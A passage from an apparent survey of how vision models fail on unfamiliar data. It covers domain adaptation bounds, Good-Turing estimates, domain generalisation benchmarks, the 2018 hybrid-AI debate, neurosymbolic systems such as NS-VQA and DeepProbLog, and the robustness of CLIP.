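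The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and cannot be enlarged forever. Hein and colleagues still found overconfidence on valid images, though it was less extreme. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of its ten labels. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

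The team then added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for a version that made the network confident, and trained the network to assign equal probability to all ten labels for that version. Average confidence on house numbers dropped to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. The network evidently learned little from the noise about unfamiliar objects in ordinary-looking photographs.

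*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets around the theorem by adding an extra label whose probability dominates all the others as an input moves away from the training data. That solves the problem at great distances, but a photograph of a motorised unicycle may not be far away in this mathematical sense, because it has the same sort of pixel values as a photograph of a bicycle.

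### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a developer can expect a model trained on one mix of situations to work on another. Their answer is an upper limit on the error. With P for the training distribution and Q for the new mix, as before, it is

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's average error on P, which the developer can measure on held-back images.

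The second is half the divergence between P and Q. Any two models of the type in use give different answers at some rate on images from P, and at some rate on images from Q. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair. The divergence does not count differences between P and Q that would not affect any such model's answers.

The last term, λ, is the total error on P and Q of the best joint model, the single model for which that total is smallest. If λ is large, no model of that type does well on both P and Q.

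The proof compares f with the best joint model, h. When f gets an image from Q wrong, either h is wrong too or the two models disagree, so f's error on Q is at most h's error on Q plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on P plus half the divergence. On P, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these bounds gives the formula. If f's error on P is 2%, half the divergence is 10 points and λ is 3 points, then f's error on Q is at most 15%.

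In practice the limit is often too high to be useful, because its second term, half the divergence, can be large. On average, two of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures of the objects that also appear in ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures, so half the divergence is at least 26 points. (Ben-David and colleagues state their result for two labels, but the three steps work for any number.) For the X-rays, half the divergence is close to 100 points. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A model that always gives the same hospital's name would agree with it on almost every X-ray from that hospital and disagree on almost every X-ray from another. The formula therefore allows an error of 100%, although the pneumonia networks lost only part of their accuracy at other hospitals.

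A developer can't calculate the limit for a truly new scene. Estimating the divergence requires images from Q, though not labelled ones, and the developer has none before the first encounter. Measuring λ requires labels from Q. λ can be very large, as with the right turn at a red light in New York, where the rule differs inside and outside the city. A model that has only the image must be wrong about each such junction in one of the two places, so over a set of them its error rates inside and outside the city add up to at least 100%.

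### Events too rare to appear in the log

Some failures need no subtle explanation, because the training data contained nothing like the event. A developer can estimate how often this will happen, even without knowing what the missing events are. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

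chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

If we take each event out of the log in turn, the rest of the log will contain another of the same type unless that type occurs only once. So if 200 types occur exactly once among 1,000,000 logged events, 200 of those events, or one in 5,000, would have been new compared with the rest of the log.

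A fleet of cars that meets 20,000 events a day would therefore meet about four of an unseen type every day. In 50 days it would log another million events, with at most about 200 new types among them. The daily number of unseen events falls as the log grows, but how quickly depends on how many very rare types there are. Even after a type has been logged once, the network has only one example of it to learn from.

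The estimate assumes that events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the fleet moves to a city with snow, or shops start to sell a new kind of scooter, the old log no longer gives the right figure, and the true rate may be much higher. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide events into types. Fine divisions such as "cyclist carrying a ladder" produce many more singletons than a single "cyclist" type. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, even when the distribution doesn't change, no estimator gets the proportion right for every possible distribution. The estimate also doesn't distinguish a harmless novelty, such as an inflatable dinosaur on the pavement, from a dangerous one.

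One hand-written rule, such as "if anything large is in the lane, stop", can cover many types of object that were not in the training data, as long as the recogniser can detect that something is there.

### Training methods meant to carry over

If shortcut features fail because their reliability changes from place to place, training data from several places should reveal them. In domain generalisation, which is based on this idea, the developer trains a recogniser on labelled images from several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of picture, and hopes it will work in a new one.

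*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, proposed a well-known method of this kind, called IRM. The early layers of a network compute features from the image, and the last layer weighs them to give a score. IRM is designed to find features for which the same last layer works best in every training domain.

In the cows and camels example, suppose the background is right 95% of the time in one region and 80% in another, while the shape is right 90% of the time in both. The best weight for a cue that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which for the background is 2.9 in the first region and 1.4 in the second, and for the shape is 2.2 in both. No single last layer that uses the background is best in both regions, so IRM should discard the background and keep the shape. But if the background were right 95% of the time in both regions, the same weight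 would be best in both, and IRM could keep it.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network must classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a network that recognised every digit would score only 75%. In training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, but in the test the link between colour and label reverses. A network trained in the ordinary way relies on colour and therefore fails the test.

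*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) then compared IRM and seven other special methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, including Colored MNIST, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, and PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one and tested on the remaining one. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

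Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ways of choosing the settings, which earlier papers often did not describe. A developer facing a new domain can choose them only with images from the training domains. They also tried choosing the settings with images from the test domain, which amounts to looking at the answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent for three of the methods. CORAL makes the features' averages and correlations alike across domains.

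| Method | All seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reported that no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, the problem its inventors had designed for it, but only with settings chosen on the test domain. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the paper compared them, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. The paper suggests that this was due to a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. The result shows that earlier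 papers had compared the special methods with weak baselines, but those methods could still be useful, since some might gain from the same improvements.

Later work on IRM was also discouraging. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) argues from theory that, outside simple linear cases, IRM and its alternatives do not fundamentally improve on ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM, which replaces the strict condition with a penalty, can miss natural invariances and do worse than ordinary training.

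Newer methods have reported gains of a few points, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 87.3% on PACS for the best method and 83.8% for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had got 85.7% from ordinary training six years earlier, and against that figure the lead shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.6. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a method that beat ordinary training on all five datasets of real images, but its settings were chosen on the test domain. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) again finds no difference between IRM and ordinary training, with both at 62.2% on PACS when the early layers are frozen, and claims gains of about two to four points for its own method.

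Baselines have improved too. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of ordinary training whose developers say it outperforms all recent special methods on DomainBed.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted whether some of these tasks were sensible. Each method assumes that something stays the same between domains, and nobody can check that assumption without data from the new domain. They saw no obvious reason why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, and pointed out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

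Spandan Madan's Harvard thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that performance on new distributions depends on the variety of the training data as well as its quantity and the design of the network. Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study fits this view, since more pictures from the same cameras hardly improved performance at new locations. But Geirhos and colleagues had warned in their paper on shortcuts that even very large and varied datasets contain many shortcuts, because most photographs of cows show them on grass, however many are collected.

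## The dispute over hybrid systems and their first tests, from 2018

In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that data alone don't explain why trained networks fail. He thought networks of the usual kind fail to learn certain general rules however long they train, so AI systems need explicit symbols as well. Three prominent AI researchers disagreed. Yoshua Bengio wanted networks that learn to reason step by step, and Yann LeCun wanted networks that learn to predict how the world will change. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), thought that the knowledge people build into a system holds it back in the long run.

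During the dispute, other researchers built and tested small hybrid systems. The results didn't settle the dispute, but they show which half of a hybrid tends to fail.

### Copying an odd number

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, relied on an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small three-layer networks to copy binary numbers, with one input node and one output node for each digit. The training examples were all even numbers. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. For 15 (1111), the output was 14 (1110).

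This happened because training changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the weights leading out of that input node stayed at their random starting values. The correct value for the last output node was also 0 in every example, so training pushed that node towards 0 whatever the input. Adding more nodes and layers made no difference. Marcus said the networks did well at interpolation, which means handling inputs surrounded by training examples, but failed at extrapolation.

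Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, set out the alternative. In ordinary software, a programmer writes an operation over a variable, such as "output = x", and the computer binds x to whatever number it receives. The operation works for any number because it doesn't depend on which ones have been tried before. Marcus conceded that such operations don't explain how a system learns, so he wanted hybrid systems. He had also called for hybrids in a 2018 Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*.

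The experiment proves less than it may seem to, because two rules fit the even numbers equally well: copy every digit, or copy every digit but the last and write 0 there. People prefer the first rule because they assume that all the digits work alike, but the examples don't establish this. A designer can build that assumption into a network by using the same weights for every digit, and the network can then copy odd numbers too. Image networks already do something similar with convolution, which applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, so that they can recognise an object after it has moved sideways. Marcus accepted this example but pointed out that convolution solves only the problem of changes in position. Everyone in the dispute agreed that a learner needs some assumptions beyond its data, but they disagreed about which ones and about who or what should supply them.

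For vision, Marcus's argument is strongest when a familiar scene calls for a new decision, as with the right turn at a red light in New York, where changing one variable was enough. It is weak when only the appearance of something has changed. Marcus illustrated the brittleness of networks with an example from Alcorn and colleagues, a school bus lying on its side in the snow, but a rule about buses cannot help until the system recognises the bus. The piano on the motorway falls between these two cases, because a general rule about obstacles applies only if the system detects the piano as an obstacle.

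For new kinds of object, Marcus argued instead that people can learn a category from a definition. He made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21, and a reader who has read that definition can say at once whether she has any. Someone could define the motorised unicycle just as quickly. But a vision system would have to connect the words of the definition to pixels, and in 2020 Marcus knew of no system that could use the precise information in a dictionary definition.

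His view has changed little. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counted language models that write and run code as hybrids, and therefore as evidence for his side. He also told TWiT, a technology podcast network, that current AI is "mostly like system one", a diagnosis Bengio shares.

### Reasoning learned inside the network

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms "System 1" for fast, automatic thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reported that Bengio used them in a lecture at NeurIPS in December 2019. He explained that a driver on familiar streets steers by habit and can hold a conversation, but has to read the signs and think in an unfamiliar area. Bengio said that current networks were good at the habitual part, and he wanted future ones to do the deliberate part too.

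He did not want to go back to hand-written rules, and he rejected the word "hybrid" when a listener applied it to his proposal. According to TechTalks, he objected that writing rules by hand becomes a bottleneck and that symbolic programs deal poorly with an uncertain and messy world. Both objections apply to the hand-written vision programs of the 1980s.

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) agreed with Marcus that larger datasets and faster computers would not be enough. They wanted to add inductive biases, which are preferences for some solutions over others, built into a network or its training. One is a preference for storing knowledge in separate pieces, so that a change in the world affects only a few of them.

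They described an experiment with two quantities, A and B, where A causes B, as altitude affects temperature. If each quantity has ten possible values, a model that follows the true direction stores 9 numbers for how often each value of A occurs (the tenth follows, because the shares add up to 1) and 90 for how often each value of B occurs given each value of A. If the frequencies of A change, only the first 9 numbers have to change. A model that runs from B to A also stores 99 numbers, but in general all of them have to change. In simulations, the model with the true direction adapted faster, and its lead was clearest after 10 to 30 new examples. With enough new data, both models recovered fully.

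The same idea might help a vision system cope with wet snow. Snow changes how a stop sign looks but not what it means, so a network that stored appearance and meaning separately would have to relearn only the appearance. But the simulated learner received A and B directly, whereas a vision system receives pixels from a camera and must first work out which quantities are worth storing. Goyal and Bengio said it was still an open question how to combine their proposed biases in a single system. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) summarises a later talk in which Bengio again described existing systems as closest to System 1 and proposed a new type of network, the GFlowNet, to fill the gap.

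Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that they found common ground on systems that combine deep learning with other methods, but differed over terminology and the history of the field. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* notes that both saw a need for the two camps to work together. The argument continued after the debate, and the event's page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five written replies that the two men posted between 26 December and New Year's Day, including a definition of deep learning.

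Some of the disagreement was only about words. In the debate, Bengio talked about networks that could pass variables by name, which Marcus recognised as a standard technique of symbolic programming. Marcus also recalled, in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, that Bengio had said deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based, a definition that would include almost anything a brain can do. According to Data Science Central, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning later seemed to hold that a model that learns to manipulate symbols is not a hybrid.

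However, the difference between built-in and learned symbols matters to anyone who relies on the system. An ordinary program executes "if turning on red is not allowed, wait" in the same way at a new junction as at a familiar one. When a network has learned to follow rules, its developers know only how often it followed them in the situations they tested. It might fail to apply a rule in an unusual situation, much as Marcus's networks dropped the last digit. On the other hand, a network that could read and apply a new traffic rule would not need a programmer to have anticipated the right variable.

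Bengio's more recent work keeps a version of this division. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two learned parts. One produces theories about the world, and the other uses them to answer questions with stated uncertainty. The proposal is aimed at safety and includes no vision results.

### Built-in knowledge against scale and prediction

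In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of the field that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but later gets in the way of methods that can make use of cheaper computing, such as search and learning. Chess programmers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion. Go and speech recognition followed the same pattern. In vision, researchers had searched images for edges, hand-designed features, or generalised cylinders, the solid shapes from which ACRONYM's users built their object models. Networks that kept only convolution and a few invariances then did much better.

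Marcus replied that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended tasks, with a fixed set of possible answers, while everyday problems are open-ended. He and Sutton also interpret the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, differently. Marcus counts it as a hybrid because it combines networks with a symbolic search tree, while Sutton sees Go as a victory of search and learning over human knowledge. Both descriptions are accurate, because a search tree is symbolic but contains very little human knowledge of Go.

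Sutton's lesson probably holds for changes of appearance. Hand-written programs handled shadows badly, and networks with more varied training data did better, though in 2020 they were still far from closing the gap. His historical examples are weaker evidence about unusual combinations and new objects, because they mostly compare systems on the task their developers had prepared them for. His argument largely doesn't apply to the New York turn. He warned against building in knowledge of an endlessly complex world, but the traffic rule is short and the city has already written it down.

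Sutton himself does not think training on ever more human text is enough. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Sutton, argues that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton pointed out that language models use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. A car can't safely learn about obstacles such as pianos by hitting them, so much of its experience would have to come from simulation.

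LeCun at first rejected Marcus's arguments, calling one of his 2018 essays "mostly wrong" on Twitter, as Marcus recounts in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. LeCun described his own plan in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One network turns the present scene into a compact description, and a second network, the world model, predicts the description that will follow a given action. Predicting descriptions instead of pixels lets the system ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. To choose an action, the system tries out several in the world model and picks the one whose predicted outcome best meets its objectives. LeCun regards this search as reasoning, and it need not involve symbols.

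A world model could help with the piano and the motorised unicycle, since a system does not need a name for a solid object to predict that the object will stay in the lane. It would not reveal the New York rule, because an illegal turn and a legal one can have the same physical result. Somebody would have to add the rule to the cost function, and LeCun's design does include a part of that function that its makers set by hand.

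A group at Meta that included LeCun tested the approach on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. At each step, it predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose result came closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported that the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The tests covered new places and new objects, but only on a tabletop, and the failure rate was substantial. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models.

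### One question through a hybrid system

The first hybrids of this period were much more modest than the positions in the debate. Most answered questions from CLEVR, a set of 100,000 computer-drawn images and about a million questions about them, which Justin Johnson and colleagues published in 2017. Each image shows three to ten solids on a grey surface. Each solid is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours.

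Kexin Yi, Jiajun Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, presented a system called NS-VQA. One network finds the objects in the image and outlines them, and another reports the properties and position of each. The result is a table. For an invented scene, it might read as follows, with the objects in order from left to right:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
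| 1 | large | red | metal | cube |
| 2 | small | green | metal | cylinder |
| 3 | small | yellow | rubber | sphere |
| 4 | large | blue | rubber | sphere |
| 5 | small | grey | metal | cube |

Suppose the question is "How many metal things are left of the blue sphere?" A third network translates the sentence into a program, without looking at the image. An ordinary computer program then executes it on the table:

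1. Keep the spheres: objects 3 and 4.
2. Keep the blue ones: object 4.
3. Find everything to the left of that object: objects 1, 2 and 3.
4. Keep the metal ones: objects 1 and 2.
5. Count them: 2.

Training the networks required several kinds of annotation. The recognisers learned from 4,000 CLEVR-style images in which every object was outlined and described. The translator was first trained on a few questions paired with the correct programs, then on questions paired only with answers, with a reward whenever its program produced the correct answer. NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the test questions correctly with 270 annotated programs, but only 74.4% with 90. People had scored 92.6%, probably missing some questions because long chains of conditions are tedious to follow.

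The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Jiayuan Mao, Chuang Gan and colleagues published in 2019, needs no annotated programs or labelled properties, though it does use a network already trained to find objects. It represents each object by a list of numbers, and each concept, such as "cube", by another list. A small network extracts the part of the object's list that concerns shape. The closer this part is to the list for "cube", the higher the probability that the object is a cube. The program's steps then use probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If object 1 is metal with probability 0.9 and object 2 with probability 0.8, the expected count of metal objects is 1.7. If the right answer is 2, training adjusts the networks to raise both probabilities. Mao and colleagues trained the system first on simple questions about scenes with few objects, then on harder ones.

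The Concept Learner answered 98.9% of the CLEVR questions correctly. Marcus cited it as a hybrid that surpassed the deep learning alternatives its developers had examined. Its accuracy was hardly better than that of MAC, a network without a symbolic program, which had already reported 98.9%. The hybrid's advantage was that it did almost as well with a tenth of the training data.

None of these scores measures performance in new situations, because the test questions and images came from the same generator as the training data. The questions in CLEVR-Humans, which people wrote freely about CLEVR images, were harder. Some of them need steps that are missing from NS-VQA's program library. NS-VQA can't execute those steps, whereas a network such as MAC can still make an informed guess. NS-VQA answered 67.8% of the CLEVR-Humans questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for MAC.

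### Red cubes

Johnson and colleagues had also designed a test of new combinations, CLEVR-CoGenT. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can have any colour in both conditions. A system trains on condition A and then has to answer questions about condition B, so it has seen cubes and red objects, but never a red cube.

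This seems to favour a hybrid, since a symbolic program can combine "red" and "cube" as easily as any other pair. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on condition A. FiLM is a single trained network, while TbD assembles small network modules for each question.

| System | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |

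The hybrid had the best score on familiar combinations and the worst on new ones. Its programs still ran perfectly, but its recogniser had learned to tell cubes from cylinders partly by colour, a shortcut that never fails in condition A. In the invented scene above, such a recogniser would probably enter the red cube in the table as a cylinder. The question about metal things would still get the right answer, but "How many cubes are left of the blue sphere?" would get 0 instead of 1. FiLM and TbD can learn the same shortcut, but they don't have to assign each object a single label before processing the question, which may be why their scores fell less.

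Yi and colleagues raised accuracy on condition B above 98% by having the recogniser judge shape from a greyscale version of the image. Mao and colleagues' Concept Learner also overfitted to colour at first. When they pre-trained the small networks that separate shape from colour and kept them fixed, the system scored 98.8% on condition A and 98.9% on condition B.

Both remedies worked because a person already knew that colour should not affect shape, or supplied a component that had learned to separate the two. The hybrid design made the fault easy to find, since anyone could see in the table that a cube was listed as a cylinder, and easy to repair without changing the rest of the system. But it did not prevent the fault, and on a road nobody knows in advance which properties the recogniser has mixed up. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, still list the need for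 annotated information, such as object outlines and attributes, as a weakness of symbolic reasoning over images.

### Learning digits from their sums

In NS-VQA, people label the concepts. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses rules to train the recogniser. In its best-known task, a programmer supplies the rule of addition, and the system receives pictures of two handwritten digits labelled only with their sum.

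Suppose that the recogniser, partway through training, gives these probabilities for two pictures:

- left picture: 3 with probability 0.6, 5 with 0.3, 8 with 0.1
- right picture: 5 with probability 0.7, 3 with 0.2, 6 with 0.1

The label says that the sum is 8. The symbolic program lists every pair of digits that adds up to 8 and, treating the two pictures as independent, multiplies the probabilities in each pair:

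- 3 and 5: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- 5 and 3: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- all other pairs: 0

The probability of the sum 8 is therefore 0.48, and the loss is −log 0.48, or about 0.73.

To see how this error trains the recogniser, consider how much each reading of the left picture contributes to the correct sum. A 3 accounts for 0.42 of the 0.48, or 87.5%, and a 5 for the remaining 12.5%. An 8 contributes nothing, since the right picture would have to be a 0. A network with a softmax at the end first computes a score for each digit, and the slope of the loss with respect to a score is the digit's present probability minus its share of the correct sum:

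- for 3: 0.6 − 0.875 = −0.275
- for 5: 0.3 − 0.125 = +0.175
- for 8: 0.1 − 0 = +0.1

Training moves each score against its slope, so the score for 3 goes up and the scores for 5 and 8 go down. The effect is the same as if someone had labelled the picture "87.5% a 3, 12.5% a 5". The same calculation for the right picture raises the score for 5. Over thousands of pairs, each digit turns up next to many others, and usually only the correct reading of the digits makes all the sums come out right. (With less varied sums, a recogniser can satisfy the rule with wrong digits, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut.)

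In the team's longer 2021 account, DeepProbLog got about 97% of sums right after training on 30,000 pairs, compared with 93% for an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly from the two pictures. With 3,000 pairs, the figures were about 92% and 78%. DeepProbLog is given the rule for addition, so it doesn't need to learn it from examples.

The rule also lets a programmer change the task without new pictures. If multiplication replaces addition, the system calculates a 0.48 probability that the digits in the same two pictures multiply to 15, and the recogniser needs no further training. As in the New York case, the system must make a new decision about a familiar scene. Rules for carrying also extend the system to numbers of any length, which are new combinations of familiar parts. But longer numbers give the recogniser more chances to make a mistake. If it reads 99% of digits correctly,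 it will read all the digits in two ten-digit numbers correctly only about 82% of the time. The addition rule also doesn't help it read a digit in unfamiliar handwriting.

### Sign shapes and solid objects

Rules can help a vision system recognise an object whose appearance has changed if they compare several sources of evidence. Nezihe Merve Gürel, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2021) tried this with road signs in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Their system, KEMLP, combines a main sign-recognising network with weaker recognisers for single properties, such as the sign's outline or the writing on it. Some rules give sufficient conditions (a sign with the word "STOP" on it is a stop sign), and others give necessary ones (a stop sign has eight sides). The system learns how much weight to give each rule, because the weaker recognisers make mistakes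 too.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, stickers on a stop sign lead the main network to give "speed limit" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" 0.3. The shape recogniser reports eight sides, which it does for 90% of stop signs and 2% of speed limit signs. If the two recognisers make errors independently, the odds of "stop" against "speed limit" become 0.3 × 0.9 to 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.27 to 0.014, and the probability of "stop" rises to about 0.95.

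KEMLP was more robust than adversarial training, the standard defence, and other baselines against several kinds of attack, including physical changes to the sign and attacks it had not been prepared for. It also did better under natural corruptions such as fog, and its accuracy on clean images stayed high. Most of these tests used deliberate attacks, and only the corruption tests bear directly on unfamiliar conditions. The benefit depends on the recognisers failing at different times. Stickers rarely change the outline of a sign, but thick, wet snow can hide the writing and the corners together, leaving the rules little to compare. The rules also cover only signs that somebody has described.

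Nishad Gothoskar, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021) went back to explicit geometry in *3DP3*. Their system takes an image from a depth camera, which measures how far away each point is, and looks for the arrangement of three-dimensional objects that best explains it. It has a stored model of each object's shape, which it can learn from a handful of depth images. For each candidate arrangement, the system calculates the depth image that the camera should have recorded, compares this with the real one, and shifts or turns the objects to reduce the mismatch. A trained network provides the starting guess. The score of an arrangement has two factors:

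probability of the arrangement given the image ∝ probability of the arrangement beforehand × probability of the image given the arrangement

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Knowledge about the world enters through the first factor on the right. Six numbers describe the placement of an object floating in space, three for its position and three for its orientation. If the object stands on a table and the system knows which face is down, three numbers are enough, two for its place on the table and one for its rotation. So when a box hides most of a mug, and many positions would match the visible rim, the system can prefer those in which the mug rests on something. Roberts's 1963 program relied on a similar assumption when it placed the lowest face of every solid on the ground.

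On real images of household objects, 3DP3 estimated positions and orientations more accurately than the trained networks it was compared with. It also handled new viewpoints, objects in contact and partly hidden objects better. These cases involve familiar things that look different or appear in new combinations, much like the tipped school bus Marcus had used to illustrate the problem. The system succeeded in them because it could calculate how a known shape looks from any side. However, the tests covered small indoor scenes with a known set of objects, and someone would have to show the system a new object, such as a motorised unicycle, before it could recognise it.

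## Training on web-scale image collections, 2021 to 2026

While some researchers were testing the first hybrids on questions about coloured blocks, others tried to fix the same failures by training networks on far more pictures. By 2021, companies were using captioned pictures from the web, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet contained. The resulting networks did much better on most of the tests that earlier networks had failed.

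A network's test score can rise because the network handles unfamiliar pictures better, or because a larger web collection used for training includes pictures like those in the test. If only the second is true, the gain won't carry over to scenes missing from that collection.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021, after training it on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that they produce similar lists for a picture and its caption.

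At each step, the computer takes a batch of N pairs and scores the similarity of every picture to every caption in the batch. If s(i, j) is the score of picture i with caption j, then

loss for picture i = −log( e^s(i, i) / (e^s(i, 1) + … + e^s(i, N)) )

This is the usual classification loss, with the captions in the batch serving as the labels. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a picture of a cow scores 6 with its own caption and 4 and 2 with the other two. The formula gives the right caption a probability of 87%, so the loss for this picture is 0.14. The computer also calculates the loss for matching each caption to its picture, and averages the two losses. In CLIP's training, each picture had to be matched with one of the 32,768 captions in its batch.

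To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and CLIP picks the phrase most similar to the picture. Users can change the list of labels after training, so a camera maker could add "a photo of a motorised unicycle" years later, but this would work only if CLIP had learned what one looks like from its captioned training images.

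The largest CLIP model and ResNet-101 both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, though only ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet's labelled images. Their equal scores make them easy to compare on shifted data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet test rebuilt by Recht and colleagues | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2 | 60.2 |
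| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |

The two models have the same ordinary accuracy, so CLIP's lead in the lower rows is a gain in effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues had rarely found the year before. The gain was about 40 points on ObjectNet's household photographs but only about 6 on the rebuilt ImageNet test, whose pictures were much like the originals.

CLIP read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling those digits in the training data, and concluded that CLIP did little about brittle generalisation itself. It relied instead on a training collection so large that nearly everything would be familiar, and the MNIST result showed how easily that could fail.

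### Where the gain came from

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so the cause of its gain in robustness was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, the mix of pictures in it, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function. To separate the effect of language from that of the pictures, they recovered the original Flickr captions for several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures and trained CLIP-style networks on the captioned pictures. Despite using captions and CLIP's loss function, these networks were hardly more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's more varied mix of training pictures was the main cause and that the other four factors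 contributed little or nothing.

Even web-scale collections contain millions of pictures of some things and only a handful of others. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues, compared how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training collections with the accuracy of 34 models on those concepts. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 50% of the time about a concept with 1,000 training pictures, and each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points. The model would need 10 million pictures to reach 90%, and that many may not exist for a rare object.

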